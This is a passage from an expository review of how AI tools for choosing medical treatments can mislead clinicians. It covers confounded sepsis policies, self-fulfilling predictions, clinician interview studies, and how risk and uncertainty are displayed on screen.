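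Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) made a similar criticism of the AI Clinician itself in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed out that in most of 500 runs in the program's original evaluation, a policy of giving nobody any drugs scored higher than clinicians' actual treatment. They then built their own version from 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. One patient's blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period while their version advised no treatment.

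The no-drug score comes from how researchers grade a policy that no patient has followed. The usual method, importance sampling, weights each past patient by how closely their treatment matched the new policy. At each step, the analyst divides the probability that the policy would choose the recorded dose by the probability that clinicians would choose it, then multiplies these ratios over the whole stay. If the policy allows only one dose at each step, a single mismatch reduces the patient's weight to zero. Stays in Gottesman and colleagues' data averaged 13 steps. If clinicians had agreed with the policy half the time, independently at each step, only about one stay in 8,000 would match throughout, or two or three patients out of 19,275.

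Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this weighting explains the odd result, because grading the no-drug policy discards every patient who received a drug and leaves the healthiest. They denied that the AI Clinician benefited in the same way, since on average it recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave, though less fluid. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and a fraction of the data, and stressed that their own program was far from ready for clinical use.

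The reply deals with the single patient's record, which came from another program and so cannot show a fault in the AI Clinician. It is less reassuring about the sickest patients, because some could still get too low a dose even if the average dose is higher. Komorowski and colleagues also said that they had restricted the program to doses that clinicians chose relatively often. By their own count, more than 5% of comparable patients had received the recommended dose in 513 of the program's 750 patient states, and 5% or fewer had received it in the other 237. There is therefore strong evidence of under-treatment by Gottesman and colleagues' program, but the question remains unresolved for the AI Clinician.

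Small technical choices also changed the advice. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups by their current measurements and trained a treatment policy, then repeated the process four times, each with a different random start for the sorting. The new policies matched the original on only 26% of treatment choices. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* reports that learned sepsis policies also changed considerably with the input features, the length of the time step and the definition of the reward.

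Later developers have dealt with overlap more directly than with confounding. *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation* (Qin, Sood and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that estimates how likely a clinician would be to choose each treatment for the patient and excludes any treatment below a set threshold. In the worked example, each drug went to at least 20% of both severe and mild patients, so A and B would both pass, and the program could still prefer the wrong one. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their adjustment does not remove bias from unmeasured confounders. They also could not measure that bias in their tests, because they scored the program's advice in a simulator trained on the same records.

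An estimate can have high statistical confidence and still mislead. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) reported that 69.9% of clinicians' recorded actions were suboptimal "with 99% confidence". That confidence level accounts for chance variation in the data, but if doctors had unrecorded reasons for their doses, adding more patients would make the wrong answer look more certain without correcting it. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues reported in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) that no hospital had yet adopted a sepsis treatment-recommendation tool of this type.

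### Estimates built from trials

A randomised trial removes confounding by indication because it assigns drugs by chance. Van Geloven and colleagues therefore call trials the only source from which ordinary prediction methods can estimate risks under each treatment. But trials often exclude older and sicker patients, and few are large enough to support a detailed model.

The most common solution is to combine a baseline risk from a large set of records with a relative effect from trials. In the worked example, treatment A multiplies the risk of death by 0.8 in severe and mild cases alike. In severe cases the risk falls from 50% to 40%, so A saves one patient in 10. In mild cases it falls from 10% to 8%, so A saves one in 50. The same relative effect can therefore produce very different absolute benefits, and a patient who dreads A's side effects might reasonably accept it for a severe case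 and refuse it for a mild one.

The calculation assumes that the relative effect is constant, and the result depends on which relative measure the developer holds constant. In a trial with equal numbers of severe and mild patients, 24% would die on A and 30% on B, an odds ratio of 0.74. If the developer applied this odds ratio to everyone, as PETRUSHKA does for the chance of stopping an antidepressant, the estimates for A would be 42.4% for severe patients and 7.6% for mild ones, instead of 40% and 8%. These errors are small, but they come from the choice of relative measure, so enrolling more patients would not remove them.

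The baseline also has to be the risk under the trial's comparison treatment. QRISK3, the current version of the British cardiovascular score, does not meet this requirement for statins. Its developers did not account for people in the data who started statins during follow-up, so a patient may have a low score partly because similar patients later took the drug. If a calculator reduced that score again by a statin's relative effect, it would understate how much the patient could benefit.

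PETRUSHKA has a related weakness because its baseline comes from patients whose doctors chose fluoxetine, who may differ from patients who would usually get something else. An error in that baseline would shift the predicted chance of stopping in the same direction for every drug. The comparison between drugs comes from randomised trials, so the drugs' ranking on that outcome should be more trustworthy than the percentages.

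A constant relative effect is a poor assumption when a drug works well in some patients and hardly at all in others. Developers can instead model how the difference between treatments changes with a patient's features. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) note in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that this requires either large, good trials with detailed information on each participant, or records in which it is reasonable to assume that no confounder is missing.

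### Why an individual effect is so uncertain

Nobody can observe the same patient on both drugs, so every estimate of an effect compares groups of people. If a trial has 1,000 patients on each drug, and 24% die on A and 30% on B, the 95% confidence interval for the 6-point difference runs from about 2 to 10 points. If only 50 patients on each drug are women over 75 with kidney disease, and their death rates are the same, the interval for that group runs from about −11 to 23 points, so A could be much better or considerably worse than B. A model can narrow this interval by using data from other patients and assuming that effects vary smoothly with age or kidney function, but the narrower interval depends on that assumption. A screen that shows average and individual effects to the same number of decimal places hides the greater uncertainty in the individual estimates.

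*Personalizing Maintenance Rituximab in Follicular Lymphoma* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly a study can run short of patients for treatment-specific estimates. The study used the records of 404 patients from one centre to estimate which patients benefit from two years of maintenance treatment with rituximab, an antibody drug, after initial therapy for a slow-growing blood cancer. The method first predicts each patient's outcome from the recorded features and, separately, the chance that the patient received the drug. It then examines whether patients who got more treatment than expected also had better outcomes than expected, and how that relationship varies between patients.

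The model was very good at predicting who would progress within 24 months, with a C-index of 0.92. But that score reflects baseline risk, and a model could reach it while being wrong about the drug's effect in every patient. To test the predicted effects, the researchers divided 77 held-out patients into four groups of about 20, from least to most predicted benefit, and compared treated with untreated patients in each. The observed benefit rose from group to group, as the model predicted. But if ten patients in a group had the drug and ten did not, a single relapse would change the difference by 10 percentage points.

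Patients whose actual treatment matched the model's recommendation progressed less often than the others (14.8% against 38.0%). But doctors may have withheld rituximab from patients who were already doing badly, which would bias this comparison in the way the method was meant to prevent. The number of patients with early progression is also uncertain, because the text gives 81 but the percentages in the table of patient characteristics imply 134. Gao and colleagues checked for overlap and calculated how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain the average effect. They call the work hypothesis-generating, which seems right, but they have also put the tool online for clinicians to try.

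Even a perfect estimate of P(Y^a = 1 | X = x) is an average over everyone with features x. In the worked example, the correct risks without information on severity are 24% on A and 30% on B, but no patient has either risk. Severe patients have a 40% risk on A and 50% on B, and mild patients have 8% and 10%. A clinician who can see how ill the patient is has information that would improve the estimate, which is a good reason to leave the decision with the clinician.

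### Predictions that change the outcome

When clinicians act on a prediction, they change the outcomes the model was built to predict. Van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy. The centre builds an accurate model of six-month survival and reserves treatment for patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who would have benefited from it, and they die sooner, as the model predicted.

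In a hypothetical example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 25% without it. When everyone is treated, tumour growth predicts survival with a C-index of 0.65. If the centre adopts the model and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, 15 more of every 100 of them die within six months, but the C-index rises to 0.73. Someone monitoring only discrimination would see an improvement.

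Calibration would change, since the model predicts 40% survival for patients who now have a 25% survival rate. But retraining the model, the routine fix, makes the problem worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that advises against ECMO when predicted survival is below 10%. It predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. Doctors withhold ECMO, these patients die, and when developers retrain the model on the new records, it predicts 0%. The retrained model fits the data better, but the records never reflect improvements in ECMO that might have saved such patients.

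Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, names four conditions for a prediction to fulfil itself: clinicians believe it (credibility), they act on it (employment), the outcome depends on what they do (employment sensitivity), and the predicted outcome occurs (realization). Human oversight could prevent either of the first two. But when an untreated patient dies, the clinician cannot tell whether treatment would have saved them, so experience with the model will tend to increase trust in it.

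A useful model can also appear inaccurate. If it predicts that a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure, and prompt treatment prevents it, the warning counts as a false alarm. A hospital might then withdraw a model that was helping patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could partly explain findings such as the Epic Sepsis Model's poor performance in validation, though they do not estimate how much.

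They also prove a result that conflicts with the usual advice to look for stable calibration. If a model is well calibrated before deployment and remains so after clinicians start to follow it, then the model did not help patients, because either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for patients in whom treatment makes no difference. The proof covers a simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone alike. It also covers only models that predict the outcome under whatever care the patient gets. A correct estimate of the risk under A specifically should remain correct when more patients take A, unless the drug, the accompanying care or the patients change in ways the model does not capture.

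In the worked example, the treatment-specific estimates are confounded. Suppose clinicians believe the displayed risks of 33.6% on A and 18% on B and switch every patient to B. Deaths rise from 258 to 300 per 1,000, and the death rate on B rises from 18% to 30%. The developer notices the poor calibration and retrains the model, which now gives the correct risk for B. But no recent patient has taken A, so the new records can't show that A would have lowered the death rate to 24%.

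*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses a partial remedy, which is to give less weight in retraining to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. The hospital would need to record which decisions clinicians made after seeing a prediction. This weighting also leaves less data to learn from, and the remaining patients may be unusual.

### What the clinician can check, and what comes before deployment

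At the bedside, a clinician can catch a wrong input or supply a fact that the model lacks, such as how ill the patient looks. The clinician can also recognise when a patient is much frailer than the people in the trials or has a disease that the developers excluded.

A clinician who knows a fact the model omits cannot always use it to correct the comparison between treatments. Suppose a doctor sees estimated risks of 33.6% for A and 18% for B and knows that the patient is severely ill. Raising both figures seems sensible, but B still looks safer. To discover that A is better, the doctor would have to know that the model omits severity and that earlier doctors gave A mainly to severely ill patients. The doctor cannot learn the second fact by examining this patient, because it concerns how hundreds of other people were treated.

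As Gottesman and colleagues point out, no statistical test can verify that a dataset includes every confounder, so developers need someone with clinical knowledge to make that judgment. Well before a tool goes live, a developer can ask clinicians who treat the disease why they choose A for one patient and B for another, and then check whether each reason is in the data. If "looked very unwell" is a common answer and the records contain nothing equivalent, the developer should not present the two percentages as a comparison of treatments.

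Before deployment, the developer and the hospital also need to agree on what the number means: the outcome, the treatments, the period and when it starts, and how the estimate handles patients who later start, stop or change treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to report this and to tell users which decisions the model is meant to support. To check overlap, the developer can count how many similar patients received each treatment and set a minimum below which the screen shows no estimate. If a trial has compared the same drugs, its average result is another check. A trial showing 24% on A and 30% on B would reveal the error in the worked example's model, provided that the patients were similar.

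None of these checks establishes that patients do better when clinicians use the tool. To test that, van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues both favour a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns access to hospitals, units or clinicians and compares their patients' outcomes. Such trials are expensive and can take years, and the model or the usual treatment may have changed before the results arrive. A hospital that deploys the tool without a trial can at least track prescribing, patient outcomes and the model's accuracy. Comparing the periods before and after deployment gives weaker evidence than a trial, because other changes in care could explain any difference.

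## Interviews and co-design: what clinicians ask to see

The FDA has listed what developers should disclose, but researchers have also asked clinicians what they want to see on the screen during appointments. Some held interviews, and others used co-design, repeatedly revising a prototype in response to users' comments. These small studies are better at revealing needs that designers missed than at showing which displays improve decisions.

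### The studies and their tools

*Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions* (Jacobs, He and colleagues, 2021) describes work with 14 primary care providers at an American academic medical center on a tool for choosing antidepressants. In 30-minute sessions, the researchers first showed ten of the providers, alone or in pairs, a rough prototype with an invented patient. It gave the patient's risk of dropping out of treatment early, the chance of staying on the same drug for three months, and the record entries that contributed most to each prediction. It also suggested drugs, using rules that two specialists in psychiatric medication had written. The researchers then redesigned the prototype and had eight clinicians try it, including four who had seen the first version.

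*Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026) reports interviews from 2024 with eight Dutch hospital clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI. The participants compared three descriptions of the same model: a Model Card, which developers write mainly for one another; Model Facts, a short summary for clinicians based on drug fact boxes; and TRIPOD-AI, a reporting checklist for journal articles. They liked the first page of Model Facts best and the Model Card least, but thought none of the three was enough alone.

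PREDICT-Kidney is a British web tool that estimates the risk of kidney cancer returning within ten years of surgery. In *Development of the PREDICT-Kidney online tool to promote informed decision-making*, Re, Stimpson and colleagues (2026) describe revising the tool with seven health professionals, six patients and five members of the public. Over three rounds of feedback, mostly in online workshops, they collected 99 comments and made 71 changes.

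Kan, Jörg and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a Cocreated Decision Aid for Patients With Depression*, interviewed seven Dutch clinicians and held focus groups with 11 patients before building a tool called I-SHARED. The tool finds past patients who resembled the new patient and improved, then shows what percentage of them received each treatment. The researchers tried more complex models but chose a simpler one that patients and clinicians would find easier to interpret.

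The percentages are still easy to misread. In the data behind the tool, 46% of patients had received medication and 8% interpersonal therapy, a talking therapy. If half the patients on each treatment improved, 46% of those who improved would have had medication and 8% interpersonal therapy, so medication would look far better even though the two worked equally well. After a focus group with seven patients, the researchers added a second chart showing the treatments of similar patients who got worse. A clinician can compare the charts to see whether a treatment was more common among patients who improved than among those who got worse, but confounding by indication could still explain the difference.

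None of these three tools shows treatment-specific risk. The dropout and recurrence scores are baseline risks, and I-SHARED shows the share of improved patients who had received a treatment, not the share of treated patients who improved. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (Parsons, Zuiderwijk-van Eijk and colleagues, 2025) reviews 21 qualitative studies, some of which tested tools that compare or recommend treatments. The review excluded mental health care, so the depression studies are not among the 21.

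*Healthcare AI Treatment Decision Support* (Burgess, Jankovic and colleagues, 2023) offers design principles to increase clinicians' adoption and trust. Mingels also presents better information partly as a way to increase adoption. Adoption is a different goal from oversight, because a screen can make clinicians more willing to use a model without helping them notice when it is wrong.

### What a screen might show

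Taken together, the studies support seven items, though clinicians did not ask for all of them in so many words.

- **The outcome and the time horizon.** One of Jacobs and colleagues' participants saw a high dropout risk and asked whether it reflected side effects or a drug that did not work, which would call for different responses. Patients in the PREDICT-Kidney workshops asked what "recurrence" meant. The case for showing the time horizon rests more on misunderstandings. In one study that Parsons and colleagues reviewed, a nurse said that emergency doctors doubted sepsis warnings about patients who looked stable, although the tool was predicting sepsis over the next four hours.

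- **The risk under each option.** Primary care providers wanted to see all suitable antidepressants together, because a list of alternatives might prompt them to consider a drug they had overlooked. In a study of seven physicians in Parsons and colleagues' review, participants highly valued a feature that compared the predicted effects of different treatments. PREDICT-Kidney's developers hope to add the individual benefits and harms of follow-up and of further treatment after surgery.

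- **The data used and the data missing.** Jacobs and colleagues' participants liked being able to add or remove a patient's conditions and see the suggested drugs change. They also noticed that the list omitted pregnancy and suicidality. Clinicians in Parsons and colleagues' review pointed out that the software could not use free-text notes or what they saw at the bedside. One described finding a patient's temperature recorded as 20, an error that is easy to catch if the screen shows the inputs.

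- **How similar the patient is to those studied.** Most of the Dutch clinicians and AI experts wanted this, so that they could judge whether a prediction applied to the patient in front of them. One clinician asked whether a model trained only on patients with a lower stage of lymph-node spread would suit a patient with a higher one. Another wanted to know about exclusions, such as pregnancy or a body mass index over 30. Mingels cites a tool for predicting the return of breast cancer after curative treatment, which gave inadequate recommendations when researchers applied it to the choice of first treatment. Clinicians also asked for the number of patients in the training data as a sign of reliability.

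- **Validation results.** Primary care providers wanted evidence from randomised trials, and one hoped for a trial showing that patients respond better when clinicians use the tool. The Dutch clinicians found the area under the curve, another name for the C-index when the outcome is yes or no, hard to translate into practice. They preferred sensitivity and specificity (the shares of patients with and without the outcome whom the model classifies correctly) at a threshold that matters for treatment. In a survey and interview study of a diabetes prediction tool, Liaw (2023) found that participants ranked two factors highest for adoption: whether the tool improves health and how accurate it is.

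- **Relation to guidelines.** One primary care provider was surprised to see nortriptyline, an older antidepressant, among the favoured drugs and said she or he would stop to think about whether the patient had migraines or other pain that it might also treat. When advice departed from usual practice, most participants were confused and abandoned it. Jacobs and colleagues therefore propose that the software explain how and why its output differs from the guideline.

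- **Factors the clinician can change.** An anaesthetist in Parsons and colleagues' review wanted to know what blood pressure would reduce a patient's risk. Clinicians had less use for explanations based on age, which they cannot alter. To answer the anaesthetist, the developer would need to estimate what happens when clinicians change the blood pressure, which a list of influential features does not show.

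Neither Jacobs and colleagues nor Mingels reports that clinicians asked for calibration, or for an explanation of how the developer separated a drug's effect from doctors' reasons for prescribing it. Sensitivity and specificity do not provide this information. In three of the 21 studies in Parsons and colleagues' review, some clinicians did want the variables behind a prediction to be causes of the outcome. Others may not have known to ask. Mingels acknowledges that many of the Dutch clinicians seemed to lack a deep understanding of AI, which may have limited their ability to say what they needed.

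### Conflicting requests

*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, November 2026) reanalysed the same 16 Dutch interviews. Clinicians emphasised how to use and act on an output within their existing work, whereas AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. A similar concern came up in the American co-design study, where one participant considered dropout a real problem but could not say what to do differently for a patient with a high score. Others suggested earlier follow-up, slower dose increases or behavioural therapy, and the researchers added these steps to the screen shown for patients in the top quarter of risk.

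Guidance on how to act can also cause problems. Some participants worried that clinicians who saw a high predicted chance of a patient staying on the same drug would space out appointments, leaving the patient to suffer side effects at home. In Parsons and colleagues' review, systems that were too directive made clinicians uneasy, and one clinician remarked that a system seemed "designed to replace doctors". *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of intensive-care clinicians using the AI Clinician, reports that those who found it most useful treated its advice as evidence to weigh alongside their own assessment. A developer could address both concerns by listing possible responses to a risk without choosing one, though someone would still have to show that those responses help patients.

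Clinicians also disagree about explanations. In 13 of the 21 studies in Parsons and colleagues' review, clinicians wanted to know which variables had most influenced a prediction. In another study, 13 critical-care pharmacists seldom followed a tool's unexplained advice on doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. The researchers attributed this to the missing explanation, but the pharmacists might have rejected the doses anyway.

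The primary care providers in the American study saw little use for an explanation of every prediction. Their appointments were short, and one called the list of record entries that influenced a prediction "a little random". They expected to decide once whether to trust the tool, relying on trials, medical societies and colleagues. Jacobs and colleagues replaced the list with a link to information on how they had validated the model. But participants wanted more detail when a prediction surprised them, such as a high dropout risk for an apparently healthy middle-aged woman.

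The two positions partly concern different questions. A clinician can decide once whether a trial has shown that a tool helps patients, but must check for each patient whether the inputs are right and whether the model suits that patient. If clinicians open an explanation only when an output surprises them, it will not help them catch an error that looks plausible. Jacobs and colleagues recognise part of this problem, arguing that if clinicians have no time to examine each output, developers must work out beforehand when the system is likely to err and when it should show nothing.

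AI experts in the Dutch interviews thought it safest for the software to block predictions for patients outside the model's scope. Some clinicians wanted to decide for themselves whether the model applied. One pointed out that a 72-year-old may be fitter than many people in their 60s, so an age limit could exclude a suitable patient. That is a good reason to let clinicians use their judgment, but if the model was not trained on patients over 70, it lacks data on the fit ones too. The experts also suggested pop-up warnings, which some clinicians expected their colleagues to ignore.

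Clinicians disagree even about whether to show a percentage. In five of the studies that Parsons and colleagues reviewed, clinicians questioned its usefulness for an individual patient. An Austrian hospital tool for delirium switched from percentages to three risk categories soon after its introduction, and clinicians found the categories easier to act on. Categories may suit a decision about whom to watch more closely, but they work less well for choosing between treatments. Bleeding risks of 3% and 6% could both be labelled "low", and the patient would not see that one drug carries twice the risk of the other.

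### Small samples and imagined use

A single participant can reveal a fault in a screen. PREDICT-Kidney uses tumour necrosis (dead cells in the tumour) as a sign of higher risk. One health professional pointed out that dead cancer cells sound like good news, and the developers rewrote the description. The correction took little effort, so it does not matter much how many people would have misread the original. How many people share a request matters more when meeting it would take up space on the screen or time in the appointment.

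The interviews cannot show what share of clinicians want a given item. Even if eight randomly chosen clinicians all asked for it, the share of all clinicians who wanted it could be as low as 63%, the lower limit of a 95% confidence interval. Mingels recruited the Dutch participants through professional contacts and LinkedIn rather than at random, and all eight clinicians worked in specialist centres. Another 18 clinicians declined, eight of them for lack of time, so the study probably missed some of those with the least time to read additional information. The November reanalysis uses the same interviews, so it does not independently confirm the first findings. Parsons and colleagues also warn against using their review to estimate how common a view is, because the original studies used different questions and published only selected quotations.

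Many participants were judging a tool they had never used with patients. Parsons and colleagues had intended to review only studies of systems in clinical use, but found so few such studies that they included simulations and mock-ups. Eight of the 21 studies they reviewed involved a system already in use. All the Dutch clinicians had come across AI at work, but only five had experience with prediction models. The others knew imaging software or chatbots.

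People can change their minds once they see a display in use. In the second round of PREDICT-Kidney workshops, patients and members of the public agreed that the risk of dying from other causes could be useful context for follow-up decisions. In the third round they saw it in a mock consultation, and several questioned its value or found it distressing for someone who had just had cancer surgery. Health professionals had been enthusiastic about including it. The developers kept the risk in the calculation but made it less prominent, and advised clinicians to focus on recurrence at the first appointment.

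What clinicians ask for may also not improve their decisions. Jacobs and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI recommendations did not make clinicians more accurate at choosing antidepressants. Disagreement with the software can still be useful. In Parsons and colleagues' review, clinicians sometimes responded to it by ordering tests, examining the patient again or consulting a colleague. But these are mostly clinicians' own accounts, and interviews cannot show whether the extra checks led to better treatment.

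Clinicians may not read the information they ask for. Developers reported that most clinical users did not engage with the American source attributes, which included descriptions of training data much like those the Dutch clinicians wanted. One of the Dutch clinicians expected the same of references to published studies, because people "don't have endless time".

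## Experiments on how risk and uncertainty are displayed

In the invented example, drug A carries a one-year risk of 2% for stroke and 6% for serious bleeding, and drug B carries a risk of 4% for stroke and 3% for serious bleeding. A designer can display these four numbers in many ways, and every row below is correct.

| Display | Stroke on A, compared with B | Serious bleeding on A, compared with B |
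|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | Halved | Doubled |
| Absolute risk difference | 2 points lower | 3 points higher |
| Counts per 1,000 patients | 20 instead of 40 | 60 instead of 30 |
| Patients treated per event | 50 to avoid one stroke | 33 to cause one bleed |
| Chance of avoiding the event | 98% instead of 96% | 94% instead of 97% |

Per 1,000 patients, A prevents 20 strokes and causes 30 extra bleeds, but "stroke halved, bleeding doubled" makes this sound like an even trade. The phrase would stay the same if strokes were ten times rarer, even though A would then prevent only two strokes while still causing 30 extra bleeds. Mixed formats are worse, because a screen that puts "halves the risk of stroke" beside "3 more bleeds per 100 patients" makes the benefit look more impressive than the harm.

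### Relative and absolute risk

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* in 2011. The review covers 35 studies of health professionals and consumers, found in searches up to October 2007. Participants were more willing to adopt a treatment when shown its relative effect than when shown the absolute difference. The gap was 0.66 standard deviations, so a typical person who saw the relative effect was more persuaded than about three-quarters of those who saw the absolute difference. Participants understood these two formats about equally well, but had more trouble with the number of patients a doctor must treat to prevent one event (the fourth row of the table). Professionals and consumers responded alike. None of the studies measured what participants went on to do.

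In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well* (Hagström, Gunnarsson and Rosenfeld, 2013), general practitioners at lectures in Sweden used keypads to answer whether they would take a drug themselves. When the question described the benefit as a 50% cut in the ten-year risk of cardiovascular death, 68% said yes. When it described the same effect as a rise from 98% to 99% in the chance of avoiding such a death, 18% said yes. In another pair of questions, about cardiovascular events over three to four years, agreement fell from 86% to 16%.

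The study's design limits what these figures can show. The same audiences answered both versions, always the relative one first, and the versions differed in whether they mentioned death or avoiding death, as well as in whether they used relative or absolute numbers. The relative question was also flawed because it left out the starting risk, which doctors needed to answer it. A doctor could reasonably say yes after picturing a fall from 20% to 10%, then say no after learning that the fall was from 2% to 1%. A screen that shows only "stroke halved" leaves out the starting risk too.

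Developers still need relative effects for the calculation because, according to *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation*, relative effects vary less between patients than absolute effects. Developers can do the multiplication in the back end and show clinicians the resulting risks. Training clinicians to resist framing seems less promising. In *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students*, which also tested residents, teaching probability and sampling reduced several framing effects, but the effect of stating the same fact positively or negatively may be among the hardest to remove.

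### Percentages, counts and pictures

Cochrane also found that people understood natural frequencies (counts such as "60 of 1,000 patients") better than percentages, but all the studies behind that finding were about diagnostic or screening tests. To work out what a positive test means, a reader has to combine how common the disease is with how often the test errs, and most of that calculation is already done when the data are given as counts. Understanding a treatment risk does not require this calculation, since 6% and 60 in 1,000 mean the same thing. The advantage of counts may therefore be smaller when a clinician compares two drugs.

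Designers who state a risk as a count also have to say what is being counted. *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2024 preprint by Gray, Page and colleagues, reviewed 130 tools that were in clinical use, in clinical testing or open to the public. One of them estimates the risk of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. It gave a test patient "30.9% - low risk". That could mean that 31% of similar people have the condition, that this patient has it on 31% of nights, or that it affects 31% of each night. "Of 100 people like this patient, 31 have sleep apnoea" can only have the first meaning.

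In *Exploring health literacy and preferences for risk communication among medical oncology patients*, 61% to 65% of patients understood risks with a small denominator, such as 1 in 5, and 36% understood those with a large one. But small denominators make drugs harder to compare. The bleeding risks would become 1 in 17 for A and 1 in 33 for B, and the reader would have to remember that the larger denominator means the smaller risk. A common denominator of 100 avoids this and keeps the numbers small, as long as no risk is much below 1%.

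A pictograph, or icon array, shows the same count by colouring some of the figures in a group. The unaffected figures stay visible, so a reader can also see that 94 of 100 patients on A do not bleed. *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026) reports that pictographs improve understanding of proportions, even among people who are poor with numbers, but this evidence comes from patients and the public. Bars take up less space, but how large a risk looks depends on the axis. A's 6% fills more than half of an axis that ends at 10% and almost none of one that ends at 100%.

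Showing several outcomes in one picture works only if no patient can have two of them. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* could use a single array because each of the 100 figures was coloured for death, survival after a major stroke, or neither, and these don't overlap. With drugs A and B, one patient might have both a stroke and a bleed, so a single array would require an estimate of how often that happens, while separate side-by-side arrays for strokes and bleeds would not.

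Showing an additional outcome can also change which treatment people choose. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a review of research on patients' decisions, describes a randomised experiment on adding chemotherapy to hormonal therapy. Participants who saw only survival figures were less likely to want the combination than those who also saw deaths by cause. Clinicians might react differently, and the experiment does not establish which group chose better.

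*Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* reports a randomised experiment on the number of options shown, in which 402 American physicians made decisions about invented patients. They chose an alternative treatment in 44.0% of decisions when the software suggested one, and in 62.1% when it suggested two or more. Part of that rise could come simply from having more alternatives to pick, because someone choosing at random between the current plan and the alternatives would switch half the time with one alternative and two-thirds of the time with two. Even so, showing more alternatives will probably change prescribing even if the risk estimates stay the same.

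### The time horizon

If the yearly risks of A and B stay constant for five years, 9.6% of patients on A and 18.5% on B will have had a stroke, and 26.6% on A and 14.1% on B will have had a serious bleed, ignoring deaths from other causes. The gap in stroke risk grows from 2 percentage points to 9, and the gap in bleeding risk from 3 to more than 12. A patient might dismiss the one-year difference and worry about the five-year one, although both describe the same drugs. If a screen showed stroke risk over five years and bleeding risk over one, A would look far better than it is.

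A survival curve plots the share of patients still alive, or still free of the event, at each point in time, so the designer does not have to choose a single date. This matters most when the curves for two treatments cross. An operation may kill some patients in the first month but save more over ten years, so bar charts of one-year and ten-year risk would make different treatments look safer. Survival curves show both the early and later risks, but they take longer to read, and a clinician may look only at the right-hand end.

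### Four kinds of uncertainty

Even if treatment A's stroke risk is exactly 2%, nobody knows whether this patient will be one of the two in 100 who have a stroke, and more data of the same kind would not settle it. Counts and pictographs show this uncertainty well because the patient could be any of the 100 people.

A risk estimate is imprecise because a different sample of patients would have produced a slightly different model and a different percentage. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes how to measure this imprecision by bootstrapping. The developer draws a new random sample from the original patients, allowing repeats, then rebuilds the model and records its prediction for the patient in question. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the predictions form an interval.

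Riley and colleagues built two models of death within 30 days of a heart attack, one from 40,830 patients and the other from 500 of them. The small model gave one patient a risk of 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%. A screen showing only "24%" would hide that the model could barely distinguish a low risk from a very high one. CRASH, a tool that predicts outcomes after a head injury, does show an interval. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability at six months, with a range from 47.7% to 69.3%. Gray and colleagues reviewed 130 tools and found that 68 gave just a probability and only a handful gave an interval.

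Showing a separate risk interval for each of two drugs can mislead clinicians. Suppose the developer estimates drug B's bleeding risk at 3%, with an interval from 2% to 4.5%, and doubles these figures to get drug A's risk of 6%, with an interval from 4% to 9%. Because the intervals overlap, a clinician might conclude that the drugs could be equally safe. But wherever B's risk falls in its interval, the model puts A's risk at twice that. For a choice between treatments, the screen should also show an interval for the difference in risk.

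A bootstrapped interval is reliable only if the records are sound and the developer built the model sensibly. Confounding by indication, for example, can leave an interval narrow but in the wrong place. Testing the model on new patients can expose some errors. Riley and colleagues show a breast-cancer model that estimated a 20% risk of recurrence for some patients, when the true risk for that group in new data was probably between 25% and 45%. A screen could show that range beside the estimate. It could also show the range of estimates from several reasonable models, though Gray and colleagues found that almost all developers present just one model.

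A verbal label such as "low confidence" takes less space, but words are imprecise too. The oncology patients differed widely in what they took "good" and "very good" to mean, so a label needs a number beside it or a reason such as "not tested in people over 80".

A risk estimate may be uncertain because the patient lacks a recent blood test or resembles few people in the training data. A warning can identify the problem, and the clinician can sometimes fix it by ordering the test. In *Be Really Careful about That* (Butler, Doubleday and colleagues, 2025), 15 physicians and nurses commented on mock-up screens for a score that warns of deterioration in hospital. One physician welcomed greying out laboratory results more than about a day old. A more elaborate chart, which used colour and shape to show the age and spread of readings, was unpopular.

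The software can also withhold the estimate. This protects patients whose estimates would be little better than guesses, but a simple rule, such as hiding every estimate with a wide uncertainty interval, could be unfair. Riley and colleagues cite a model predicting emergency care after chemotherapy, where the estimates were more uncertain for Black patients than for others. Under such a rule, Black patients would go without an estimate more often.

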